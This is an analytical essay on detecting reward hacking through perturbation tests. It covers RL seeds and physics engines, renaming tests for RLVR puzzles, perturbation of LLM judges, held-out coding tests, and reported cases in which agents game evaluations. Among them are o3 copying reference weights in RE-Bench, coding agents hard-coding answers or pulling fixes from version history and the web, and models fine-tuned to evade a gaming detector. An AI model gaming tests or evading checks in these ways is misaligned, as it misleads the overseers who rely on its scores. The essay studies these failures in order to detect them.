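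Thompson's tone detector recovered, which suggested that a genuine solution might be easier to repair than an exploit. But Go-Explore shows that a failed repair is only weak evidence of an exploit. When the researchers trained on a single sequence that finished the first level, only 40 percent of attempts succeeded. They solved this by training on ten sequences at once.

Adding randomness from the start can help keep the search from returning fragile solutions. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that does this, by training a policy during the search and using it to return to earlier situations. With some knowledge of the game built in, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, against 1,731,645 for the two-phase version with similar knowledge. On Pitfall the scores were 20,093 and 102,571. The comparison is loose, since the two versions trained differently and the policy-based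 version's scores were still rising when training ended. The researchers also point out that no policy can reliably repeat some lucky sequences, and that searching under noise reveals this early.

### Retraining and rerunning

In reinforcement learning, "a new seed" can mean a new evaluation seed or a new training seed. Rerunning a fixed policy with new evaluation seeds checks whether that policy works. Retraining with a new seed produces a different policy, so it checks how reliably the algorithm finds a good one. A poor result after retraining is not evidence that the original policy was an exploit.

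In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that the training seed can greatly change results. They trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages were so far apart that a reader could have taken them for different algorithms.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, used 100 training seeds for each combination of task, algorithm and simulator. One task was cart-pole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and can score up to 200. In one simulator, agents trained with DQN averaged 126, with a standard deviation of 68 between agents. Each agent's score was an average over 100 trials. Since a single trial scores between 0 and 200, its standard deviation can't exceed 100,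 and the standard error of the average can't exceed 10. Nearly all of the spread therefore came from the training seed, so retraining an agent could change its score far more than rerunning it.

In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to walk more smoothly. In one long training run, their method reduced joint acceleration by 59.5 percent compared with a baseline. When they trained both methods from scratch with three seeds, the reduction was 7.2 percent, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.45). Luck could explain the gap, as it could for any result picked for its high score, but the long run also continued from an earlier checkpoint, so the two experiments differed in more than the seed. The smaller figure weakens the claim that the method produces smooth walking, but it doesn't show that the humanoid from the long run cheated, and that humanoid did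 move more smoothly.

Exploits can be more consistent across training seeds than good policies. Fu and colleagues also trained humanoids with Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the reward function. The reward gave a bonus for staying upright and did not penalize standing still. With all three training seeds, the humanoid wriggled its legs and collected the bonus, finishing within 3 millimeters of where it had started. Checking whether retraining reproduced the policy would not have exposed this exploit.

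### Timesteps and learning

Simulated control tasks have two timesteps. The physics timestep is the simulated time between updates to the motion, and the control interval is the time between the policy's actions. Go-Explore's robot arm acts 12.5 times per second, and the simulator computes 80 physics steps of 0.001 seconds each between actions. A researcher can shorten the physics timestep without changing how often the policy acts, and this perturbation would expose creatures like Sims's twitching swimmers.

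Shortening the control interval is a different matter if the researcher also retrains the policy. Corentin Tallec, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) that value-based methods such as DQN fail as this interval shrinks. These methods learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards, and then choose the action with the highest value. For a short control interval *h*:

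*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *V*(*s*) + *h* × *A*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of the state under the policy, and *A*(*s*, *a*) is the rate at which taking *a* gains or loses reward relative to the policy's usual behavior. As *h* shrinks, the values of all actions approach *V*(*s*), because an action that lasts a moment barely matters. The network's errors don't shrink with *h*. Suppose one action gains 2 points per second more than another and the network's estimates are off by about 0.05. At an interval of 0.1 seconds, the gap in value is 0.2, so the network can usually tell which action is better. At 0.001 seconds, the gap is 0.002, and the choice is close to random.

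Random exploration also becomes less effective, because many brief random pushes tend to cancel out. A learning algorithm can therefore fail when its simulation becomes more precise, even if nothing it learned earlier depended on a flaw. Tallec and colleagues addressed this by learning the advantage *A* directly, scaled so that its size stays constant when the interval shrinks.

A timestep experiment in *PhySA* is harder to interpret. MuJoCo normally computes five substeps of 0.003 seconds between the humanoid's actions. Fu and colleagues retrained their policies with three seeds and a physics timestep of 1/60 of a second, more than five times coarser. Joint acceleration was nearly five times higher. They attribute this to brief spikes when a foot hits the ground, which the five substeps normally average out. They think the smoothness reward still pushes policies in the right direction, and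 only its scale depends on the timestep.

This may be right, but the experiment can't show it conclusively, because the retrained humanoid may also have learned a rougher gait. Running one trained policy at both timesteps would at least have kept the policy fixed. If joint acceleration rose while the humanoid traveled the same distance with a similar gait, most of the increase would come from the measurement.

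### The same policy in another physics engine

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested their trained agents, unchanged, in other physics engines that implement the same tasks. SAC is another common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and Gym here means the cart-pole physics built into the OpenAI Gym toolkit.

| Task and algorithm | Trained in | Average score there | Tested in | Average score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
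| Cart-pole, PPO | ODE | 195 | Gym | 118 |
| Cart-pole, PPO | ODE | 195 | PyBullet | 23 |
| Inverted pendulum, SAC | MuJoCo | 199 | PyBullet | 130 |
| Inverted pendulum, SAC | PyBullet | 153 | MuJoCo | 2.4 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | MuJoCo | 1,709 | PyBullet | 1,141 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | PyBullet | 1,855 | MuJoCo | 95 |

Across all the algorithms tested on these three balancing tasks, changing the engine cut the average score by more than half in 15 of 22 cases. So 68 percent collapsed, though as far as anyone knows these policies simply balanced a pole. Even if every exploit collapsed under the same change, a collapse would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.68, or about 1.5, in favor of an exploit. A researcher who thought an exploit was 30 percent likely would raise that to 39 percent after seeing a collapse. These 22 cases aren't a random sample of genuine solutions, but they suggest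 that a collapse in another engine is weak evidence of an exploit by itself.

The direction of the change matters as much as its size. SAC agents trained in MuJoCo kept about two thirds of their score in PyBullet, while agents trained in PyBullet kept under 2 percent in MuJoCo. This difference probably doesn't mean that the first group learned to balance a pendulum and the second learned to cheat. Agents trained in MuJoCo with an algorithm called DDPG even improved when moved, averaging 17 in MuJoCo and 105 in PyBullet.

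Averages also don't show how much the outcome depended on the training seed. Of the 100 DQN agents trained on cart-pole in ODE, about 50 scored close to the maximum of 200 in Gym, although the average was only 117. A researcher who had only one of these agents could have concluded that the policy transferred perfectly or that it was fragile.

Switching to a new engine is a large perturbation, because it changes how the simulation handles contact, friction and time all at once. It can also change the task. In PyBullet's version of a task with a four-legged walker, most of the numbers that describe the walker's state are dummy values, so a policy trained there was unprepared for MuJoCo, where all the numbers are real. Fu and colleagues met a similar problem when they moved their reward to the Unitree G1 robot. The reward gave a bonus whenever the torso was at least 1.1 meters high, but the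 G1 is only 0.793 meters tall, so it never earned the bonus and instead received a penalty at every step. Correcting the threshold restored the bonus, but the gain in smoothness still didn't carry over. Tools such as SimuGuard, which change one parameter within a single engine, are therefore more informative than switching engines.

### Policies that memorize a benchmark

Benchmarks for robot policies have run into the same problem as deterministic Atari games. LIBERO tests whether a policy can carry out written instructions, such as moving a bowl to a plate, from a stored set of starting states. Many recent policies do very well on it. In 2025, two groups released extended versions, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, to test whether policies would still score well when the scenes changed.

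Robot-control models that did well on LIBERO tasks mostly failed when the tasks were changed. LIBERO-PRO changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and reported that models with success rates above 90 percent on the standard tasks fell to zero. Some models kept making the same grasping movement after researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. LIBERO-Plus reported that success rates fell from 95 percent to below 30 percent after modest changes. Changes to the camera angle and the robot's starting pose were among the most damaging.

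Whether this kind of memorization is an exploit depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a factory arm always finds the same part in the same place, replaying a fixed movement is a good solution. But the Arcade Learning Environment was built to measure general competence, and the Brute scored well only because the emulator never varied. The lack of variation is therefore a flaw in the evaluator, and a memorized sequence meets the definition of an exploit. Machado and colleagues also give a practical reason to treat it as one, since agents in most real problems can rarely reproduce an exact sequence of events.

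Ecoffet and colleagues drew a similar distinction between problems that require a policy to handle randomness only after training and problems that require it to do so during training too, as when a robot has to learn in the real world. They see no principled objection to using a deterministic search for the first kind. A recorded sequence is a legitimate intermediate step for those problems, provided that nobody reports its score as that of a finished policy.

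A robot policy's behavior after a perturbation is often more informative than the drop in its score. A policy that can't find the bowl after the camera moves may still recognize bowls, but only from the angle it trained on. That is a real limitation, though it may not matter if the camera is fixed. A policy that makes the same reach after someone replaces the bowl with another object was probably not following the instruction in the original scene either, even though it succeeded there.

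## Experiments that perturb tasks given to language models

A written puzzle is easier to perturb cleanly than a physics engine, because a researcher can rename every object in the puzzle and know that nothing else has changed. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on this, called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing.

One study examined models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has become the main way to improve reasoning in language models. The model answers a question, a verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and training makes accepted answers more likely. Training can therefore reward answers that exploit flaws in the verifier's code.

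### Renaming the trains

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and states which trains are eastbound and which are westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions.

In the simplest example, train0 pulls a red car and is eastbound, while train1 pulls a blue car and is westbound. A genuine answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". But a model can answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which only repeats the labels given in the question.

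The verifier applies an answer to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right directions. It can't compare the answer word for word with a reference solution, because the same rule can be written in many ways. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification, and both answers pass it. The researchers then rename train0 to t1, train1 to t2 and the cars to c1 and c2, keep the colors the same, and apply the same answers again.

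| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car and t2 does not |
| "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" | Passes | Fails, because it does not imply that t1 is eastbound |

The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. The model answers only once, so they don't need access to its weights or reasoning.

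Some shortcuts looked more like rules. On one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has any one of a list of named cars, which is the same list of trains in another form. Renaming also exposes this shortcut, but a verifier that only rejected bare lists would have accepted it. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may lead models to conceal their exploits. A simpler explanation is that the model had only a list and wrote it as a rule because the puzzle required one.

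### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles across 20 difficulty levels to models from 2025 and earlier. The eight models they classed as not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts, though they had many opportunities. GPT-4o, for example, solved only 1 percent of the 250 hardest puzzles.

The other models produced 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20, though the counts in the paper's table add up to 41 and 459. One small model, GPT-5 Nano, accounts for 368 of the 500 in the table, but without it there are still only 4 in levels 1 to 10 and 128 in levels 11 to 20.

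Shortcuts also became more common when a model used more computation on each answer. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Over the same range, its success rate on the hardest 250 puzzles rose from 8 to 44 percent, which left fewer unsolved puzzles where it could use a shortcut. Of the hardest puzzles it did not genuinely solve, it passed the verifier with a shortcut on none at low effort, about 9 percent at medium and about 42 percent at high.

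The shortcuts could change which model looks best. The table below averages over all 1,000 puzzles, using the paper's counts.

| Model | Answers that survive renaming | Answers that pass the original verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 80% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 47% | 84% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the three models under the original verifier. With new names, it ranks first, and GPT-5 Nano loses nearly half its score.

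The link between RLVR and shortcuts is imperfect. Two models trained with RLVR, Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters, also produced no shortcuts, and neither did GPT-5 mini at low effort. OpenAI does not publish its training methods in detail, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of its models were trained with RLVR. The open Olmo models give firmer evidence of the link. Olmo 3.1, which had the same setup as Olmo 3 32B but more RLVR, produced 13 shortcuts.

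### Training with each verifier

To check whether the verifier causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles. They rewarded one copy using the original verifier and the other using a verifier that renames the objects first. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and the maximum reward was 10.

In the first run, the model trained only on the reward from the original verifier, but the researchers also tracked the reward under renaming. The two rose together until about step 250. After that, the original reward kept climbing while the reward under renaming leveled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the run that trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero.

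There was only one run per verifier, so the timing of the split could be specific to that training seed, but a gap of a third of the maximum reward is hard to explain by chance. In the second run, training on renamed puzzles removes the reward for naming trains, but this doesn't show that exploitation ended. The gap measures only answers that depend on names, so it would miss other kinds of exploits.

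Researchers disagree about where such exploits come from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts the view that RLVR amplifies hacking with the view that the trained model inherits any hacking from its base model. On the second view, training raises the total probability of the answers that a verifier accepts but doesn't change their proportions relative to one another.

Inheritance could explain why shortcuts are concentrated in hard puzzles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained model lists the trains once in 10,000 attempts at any puzzle. On an easy puzzle that it solves half the time, lists make up 0.02 percent of accepted answers. On a hard puzzle that it solves once in 20,000 attempts, they make up two thirds. Training that only favors accepted answers would then produce lists on hard puzzles and rules on easy ones. The untrained models produced no lists in 1,000 puzzles,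 but that can't rule out a starting rate of one in 10,000, so the result is compatible with both views.

The verifier's verdicts alone are not enough to find the problem during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) establishes limits on detecting hacking from that feedback, and shows that a correction based on separate audits can reduce hacks while raising correctness. Renaming is an audit of this kind that takes little effort, since the verdict after renaming contains information that the first verdict does not. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier before any training, which means feeding it many odd inputs to see whether it accepts wrong ones.

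### Why renaming is close to an ideal axis

Renaming the trains meets both conditions for a good perturbation almost perfectly. New names are certain to break an answer that lists trains by name, while a rule that mentions only colors, lengths and other properties must, by logic, give the same result whatever the trains are called. The collapse rate for genuine rules is therefore zero, so the likelihood ratio of a collapse is infinite, and one collapse is enough to show that an answer is not a genuine rule. In the physics-engine experiments, by contrast, 68 percent of the apparently competent cases lost more than half their score.

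The result doesn't depend on chance either, because the researchers retest a fixed answer instead of asking the model for a new one. Asking again with renamed objects would be a different experiment, since a model that reasons well about trains might do worse on a puzzle about t1 and c1 without the familiar words to help it.

The new names must not appear in the original puzzle, as in the example above. If a researcher instead shuffled the existing names among ten trains, five of them eastbound, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that the same five names ended up on the eastbound trains, and a plain list of eastbound names would then pass. With two trains, one of them eastbound, the chance would be 1 in 2.

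Passing a perturbation test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a model described each eastbound train in full, as "three cars, the first red and short, the second blue and long", and joined the descriptions with "or". This answer would still pass if the trains were renamed, because it names none of them, but it captures no pattern and would fail on trains that the model hadn't seen. To catch it, a researcher would have to generate new trains from the hidden rule or limit the length of the answer.

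Helff and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only logic puzzles about trains, and that the behavior may not carry over to mathematical or causal reasoning. The test itself may also be hard to apply to other tasks. It requires agreement in advance about which words are arbitrary labels and which carry meaning. That is possible for these puzzles but harder for most tasks.

### Changing the format of an answer

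When one language model grades another's summary, the closest equivalent to swapping names is changing the formatting, because a researcher can't safely swap the names in a summary. Akter and colleagues noted that models can raise their scores with bullet points, headers and extra length without writing anything more useful, and they designed the Evaluator Stress Test to detect this.

The test changes each answer in two ways. Format perturbations turn paragraphs into bullets, remove headers or alter other markup, while keeping the content and holding the length within 5 percent. Content perturbations paraphrase the answer or extract its key information while keeping the format. The judge scores five versions of each kind. Let *J*(*y*) be the judge's score for the original answer *y*. The average fall in score under each kind of change is:

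Δ_format = average of *J*(*y*) − *J*(*y* with its format changed)

Δ_content = average of *J*(*y*) − *J*(*y* with its content changed)

The test combines them into one statistic, in which *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

*G* = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + *ε*)

A high *G* means that format accounts for most of the score's sensitivity, and Akter and colleagues flag an answer as gaming when *G* exceeds 0.6. The second perturbation is useful as a control, because a fall in score under reformatting is weak evidence of gaming if the judge's scores fall after any edit.

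#### A statistic that leaves its range

Akter and colleagues state that *G* lies between 0 and 1, but their example of gaming falls outside that range. Its format sensitivity is 0.31 and its content sensitivity is −0.12, so *G* = 0.31/0.19, or about 1.6. The formula stays between 0 and 1 if neither sensitivity is negative. The table adds two invented cases to show how badly the formula can fail otherwise.

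| Case | Δ_format | Δ_content | *G* | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their gaming example | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Their legitimate example | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No |
| Invented | 0.31 | −0.30 | 31 | Yes |
| Invented | 0.31 | −0.32 | −31 | No |

The two invented answers are almost identical and both depend heavily on format, yet the test flags only one of them. Counting a negative sensitivity as zero would fix this, since *G* would then be 1 in all three cases with a negative value.

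The paper's theoretical guarantee has the same weakness. For any flagged answer, it gives a lower bound on the judge's score minus the answer's true quality. With the threshold at 0.6 and the largest allowed audit error, the bound is 1.5 × Δ_content − 0.15, which comes to −0.33 for the gaming example. This guarantees only that the judge did not underrate the answer by more than 0.33, which is no evidence of gaming.

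The direction of the change also matters. Akter and colleagues report that adding bullets and headers raised scores by 0.23 on average while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08, and they interpret this as a sign of format exploitation. The gain shows that a model could exploit this judge by adding formatting, but the answers that gained were not yet using it. To show that a particular answer exploits the judge, a researcher would have to remove its formatting and see the score fall.

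Content perturbations have to pass the same check for unchanged meaning as format perturbations, so a good summary's score should barely fall under paraphrase. Both sensitivities are then close to zero, and small fluctuations determine their ratio. For example, drops of 0.02 under reformatting and 0.01 under paraphrase give a *G* of 0.67, which is high enough to trigger a flag.

#### Results with language models

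Akter and colleagues fine-tuned language models against fixed judges on four tasks, including summarization and long-form question answering. Three people labeled each of 1,200 cases as gaming or not. Over ten checkpoints of summarization training, the correlation between the GPT-4 judge's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so the models learned to raise the judge's scores in ways that people didn't value.

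The paper's headline figures, a precision of 74.2 percent and a recall of 78.6 percent, look slightly too high. They match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in one breakdown, and elsewhere the paper gives 71.7 and 75.2 percent for the same 1,200 cases.

The Evaluator Stress Test is also used with two detectors that don't perturb anything. One tracks the correlation between the judge and human raters, and the other checks whether the reasoning in an answer is valid. Removing the Evaluator Stress Test lowered the combined *F*1 score, which averages precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. A judge with a prompt hardened against gaming scored 0.700 without any perturbation. On average, then, the perturbations improve only slightly on the other methods.

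The stress test contributes more on the exploits it targets. Alone, it caught 76 percent of the gaming that depended on format, while the correlation tracker caught 48 percent. The stress test missed most confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, which don't depend on format, but the tracker caught 67 to 71 percent of them. The tracker benefits from human scores, which are close to the true objective, but people have to supply them.

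Models could also learn to evade the test. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models with a description of the detector and told them to keep gaming, the detector's precision fell to 65.9 percent and its recall to 68.7 percent.

#### When the perturbation changes the meaning

The study provides rare figures on the effect of invalid perturbations. An automatic check compared each altered answer with the original, using a similarity measure and a model that judges whether each text implies the other. About 94 percent of the format perturbations passed. The test's false-alarm rate was 6.2 percent for perturbations that passed and 18.3 percent for those that failed.

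About 17 percent of the cases were gaming. If the test still caught 78.6 percent of them, about 72 percent of its flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 6.2 percent. At a rate of 18.3 percent, only about 47 percent would be correct, so most of the flagged answers would be honest. Having people spot-check the doubtful cases lowered the false-alarm rate to 4.2 percent.

A perturbation can pass the automatic check and still change the meaning. In samples of 100 perturbations of each type, human raters judged only 87 percent to be equivalent to the original. Akter and colleagues also found 23 cases that passed although people saw a change of meaning, and in those the correlation between *G* and the human labels dropped to 0.31. With the trains, logic guarantees that a rename preserves the task, but with prose this has to be checked empirically, and the check has its own error rate.

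#### The reinforcement-learning half

Akter and colleagues say that in reinforcement learning the test perturbs physics parameters, boundary conditions and observation noise. Their appendices describe no such experiment, only the six detectors from the preprint by Shihab and colleagues, with identical results for every category of hacking. They therefore assume that an agent's reward disappears when physics parameters change, and only their language-model study measures the effect of a perturbation.

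### New test cases for programs

For programs, the most common perturbation is to run the code on inputs that its writer has not seen. *EvilGenie* tests how well this works on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. It gave each coding agent a folder with the problem, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, but held back 30 percent of the test cases, up to ten. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, with models from 2025.

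The researchers classified heuristics, which are programs that use some real method but don't solve the whole problem, separately from hard-coded answers and edited test files. One program from Claude Code searched thoroughly when the input was small and printed 0 when it was large, because 0 was usually right.

Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were legitimate attempts. Of the legitimate attempts, three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one held-out test, which is closer to graceful degradation than to collapse, so counting failures gives more information than recording pass or fail.

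We can also estimate real collapse rates for this axis from the published tables. Converting the percentages back into counts gives the following, give or take one submission that the tables classify in two ways. We count heuristics as exploits, and correct programs as genuine even if the agent tampered with a test file.

| Submissions that passed all visible tests | Passed all held-out tests | Failed a held-out test |
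|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 6 | 10 |
| Genuine solutions | 269 | 4 |

Exploits failed the new tests 63 percent of the time and genuine solutions 1.5 percent of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 43. Before the rerun, a submission had about a 5.5 percent chance of being an exploit. Passing lowered that chance only to 2.2 percent, but failing raised it to 71 percent, so failure on this axis is strong evidence of an exploit.

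#### Why exploits passed the held-out tests

Three of the six exploits that passed were heuristics by Claude Code. *EvilGenie* attributes this to a poor spread of test cases. The held-out tests were drawn at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so a heuristic that fits the pool tends to pass both. A heuristic that is right on 95 percent of the pool has a 60 percent chance of passing ten held-out tests. One that is right on 80 percent has an 11 percent chance, but it would rarely have passed the visible tests, so the heuristics that reach the held-out tests are mostly those that fit the pool well. Inputs of a different kind, such as a batch of only large ones, would be more likely to break them.

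The other three were hacks on problems with faulty tests. In nine of the 154 problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One problem asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. If the problem hadn't limited the size of the numbers, infinitely many pairs would have been correct for the simplest input, but the script accepted only 20250126 and 1. An agent could hardly pass without hard-coding that pair. On these nine problems, Codex hard-coded answers 44 percent of the time and Claude Code 33 percent, compared with 0.7 and 2.1 percent on the rest.

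Some hacks failed the visible tests and so never reached the held-out stage, as when Claude Code hard-coded a few of the answers and got others wrong. A test for suspicious successes doesn't need to cover these hacks because they earned no high score, but a researcher who wants to know how often agents try to cheat still has to look at failures. Programs that alter or bypass the test harness are even harder to catch with held-out tests, because new inputs may not affect them.

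#### Reading the code instead

*EvilGenie* also used language models as judges. A judge read the problem and the submitted program, without running it, and classified the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed no cases that the researchers knew of and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which it classified as a heuristic because the code contained an adjustable parameter.

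With the faulty problems included, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the submissions and missed 16.7 percent of the true cases. Both misses involved a problem whose test case was wrong. The program contained special code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected. GPT-5 did not have the tests, so the code probably looked like an honest mistake. Two of the wrongly flagged programs computed the correct answer and hard-coded only the number of decimal places.

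The miss rate of 16.7 percent comes from two misses in only 12 true cases, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 48 percent. The measured rate may also be too low because, apart from spot checks, people reviewed only the submissions that a judge or another detector had flagged, so an exploit that fooled every detector would count as genuine.

Even so, the judge caught most of the hacks, while held-out tests exposed 7 of the 14 that the researchers identified across the three agents. When they extended the benchmark to more models, they dropped the held-out tests and relied on GPT-5 alone. They still consider held-out tests useful as a cheap first filter, and note that text planted in the code to mislead a judge does not affect tests that run the program on new inputs.

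Judges probably look more accurate on contest problems than they would on other code, because the programs are short and have one clear purpose. According to *EvilGenie*, researchers found that judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, than on LiveCodeBench. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also measured a miss rate of 16.7 percent on its more complex tasks, but a false-accusation rate of 4.6 percent.

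## Observed exploits that survive every change of seed or input

Held-out tests can expose a program that memorized its answers, but they do little against one that controls how the test harness reports the result. For an input *x*, the harness computes the score in three steps:

score = verdict(compare(output(*x*), expected(*x*)))

A new seed or input changes only *x*. If a submission makes the last step return "pass" whatever the comparison finds, the score is the same for every *x*. A submission that reads the expected answer and prints it also survives, as long as the harness stores each new answer in the same place. Changing *x* doesn't change what either exploit depends on, so the test fails the first of its two conditions. A constant score isn't suspicious by itself either, because a correct sorting program also passes on every list.

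### Early cases from evolved programs and a boat race

The GenProg program that deleted its target files had an exploit of this kind. Its score came from a comparison with files it could reach, so a new input would only have given it another target file to delete. It would have failed if the harness had protected the files or restored them before the comparison. The GenProg sorting program that returned an empty list did not tamper with anything, and only a new check that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught it.

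OpenAI's 2016 boat-racing agent exploited the game's scoring rule by circling a lagoon to hit targets for points. The targets reappear in every run, so a new seed would not have removed the exploit. Steering noise might have disrupted the agent's timing and lowered its score, but it would also have hurt an agent that raced normally. Ranking boats by finishing position would have exposed the exploit, because a boat that keeps circling never finishes the race.

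Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved a way around randomization. They are small programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for computer time. According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria wanted to see how they would evolve if no mutation could speed up their copying. His system measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates leveled off for a while, then rose again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

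Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as in the real one. This exposed the organisms that depended on the fixed inputs, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. If an organism performs them with probability *p*, it looks slow in a single test with probability 1 − *p* and then gains speed in the real environment with probability *p*. The chance of both is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at one in four when *p* is ½.

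Repeating the test would have reduced the problem but not ended it. With *n* independent tests the chance becomes *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is highest at *p* = 1/(*n* + 1). For ten tests the peak is about 3.5 percent, and a large population produces enough mutants for some to get through. Ofria solved the problem by dropping the separate test and tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the real environment. He removed any organism that copied faster than its ancestors had.

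### METR and the copied weights

Evolution needs many generations to find such a flaw, but a language-model agent can sometimes find one by reading the files around it. In June 2025, METR reported that models were reward hacking in its evaluations. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), simple automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning was enough to detect and catalog the cases. METR concluded that the models knew users would not want this behavior.

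One of the most affected tasks comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. The agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, and its score is the logarithm of the running time. The result is valid only if the trained weights differ from a reference model's by less than 5.3 in total. A script that skips the training and copies the reference weights runs very fast, and its weights differ by zero.

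A faster computer or a new random seed does not affect this exploit. New training data would not expose it either if the evaluators stored the new reference weights where the agent could read them. Removing the reference weights from the agent's machine would expose it.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes how an engineer repeated the experiment over one week. He ran OpenAI's o3 ten times on this task, and a language model judging the transcripts classified all ten runs as reward hacking. In one, o3 wrote "Real training is unnecessary for scoring". Adding a sentence that forbade copying the reference model made no difference, and neither did a much longer and clearer prompt. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. When he rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning, o3 hacked the task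 again.

A drop from ten in ten to three in ten is unlikely to be chance, but he had tried several wordings and checked the judge on only a few examples. The prompt is also an unusual thing to perturb, because it changes how often the agent writes an exploit but doesn't change the score of a script that copies the weights.

METR's hacking rates vary widely by task. The replication gives METR's own figure for the fine-tuning task as almost 100 percent. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) gives 100 percent for certain RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites METR for hacking in more than 30 percent of evaluation runs with o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *EvilGenie* cites a much lower rate for GPT-5, 18 hacks in 789 samples (2.3 percent), on RE-Bench and a second set of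 METR tasks.

These figures can't be combined into one rate of cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that METR's rates are specific to its tasks and to the software around the model, and that exploiting visible test cases is a different mechanism from altering the evaluation's timer. The survey asks researchers to state whether the model could inspect the scoring code. Access to that code probably explains much of the variation, since an agent that can read how the score is computed doesn't need to find a flaw by trial and error.

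### Answers in the version history

A copied answer is especially hard to expose because it can be correct. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, the SWE-Bench Pro score of a Laguna M.1 training run rose by 20 percent to about 64 percent, which would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

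Each SWE-Bench Pro task gives the agent a real bug report from a public software project and the project as it stood before the fix. The task files still contained the project's later version history, so the agent could search it for the developers' fix and copy it. IQuest-Coder-V1, another coding model, had done something similar on a related benchmark, SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues report that its claimed score was 81.4 percent and that roughly a quarter of its correct answers came from version history.

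Poolside's team suspected a hack because the jump in score did not show up on other benchmarks. That comparison worked, but it could have missed the hack, because the team later found the same leftover history in another benchmark and in the code that builds a third. If the agent had copied fixes on all three, its scores would have risen on all of them.

Rescoring the submitted patch would not have exposed the exploit. The patch was the fix that the project's developers had written, so it should pass new test cases, a stricter scorer and a clean environment. The exploit makes the score misleading as a measure of the agent's ability to fix bugs, and detecting it requires rerunning the agent without access to that fix.

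After Poolside removed the later history, the agent tried to download the project from GitHub. The team explored blocking GitHub, but other parts of the evaluation needed it to install software, and agents had legitimate reasons to read code there. With GitHub blocked, agents looked in web archives and package registries. Some of these attempts failed, but Adams and colleagues conclude that no change to the benchmark alone can prevent this exploit while the agent has network access.

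Another reported case is hard to classify. On a task to reverse-engineer an image renderer, the agent found a similar renderer on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Software engineers often do this. If the score is meant to predict how the agent will do in ordinary work, blocking the web may make the evaluation less accurate, and a lower score afterwards would be weak evidence of cheating.

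*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes an exploit in scheduling algorithms that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for a task called CloudCast. While the evaluator was running them, some of the programs found its scoring functions, used them to score several alternatives, and returned the best one. Such a program would probably do as well on new inputs, since it can repeat the exploit on each one. Moving the scoring functions where the program cannot access them would prevent the exploit.

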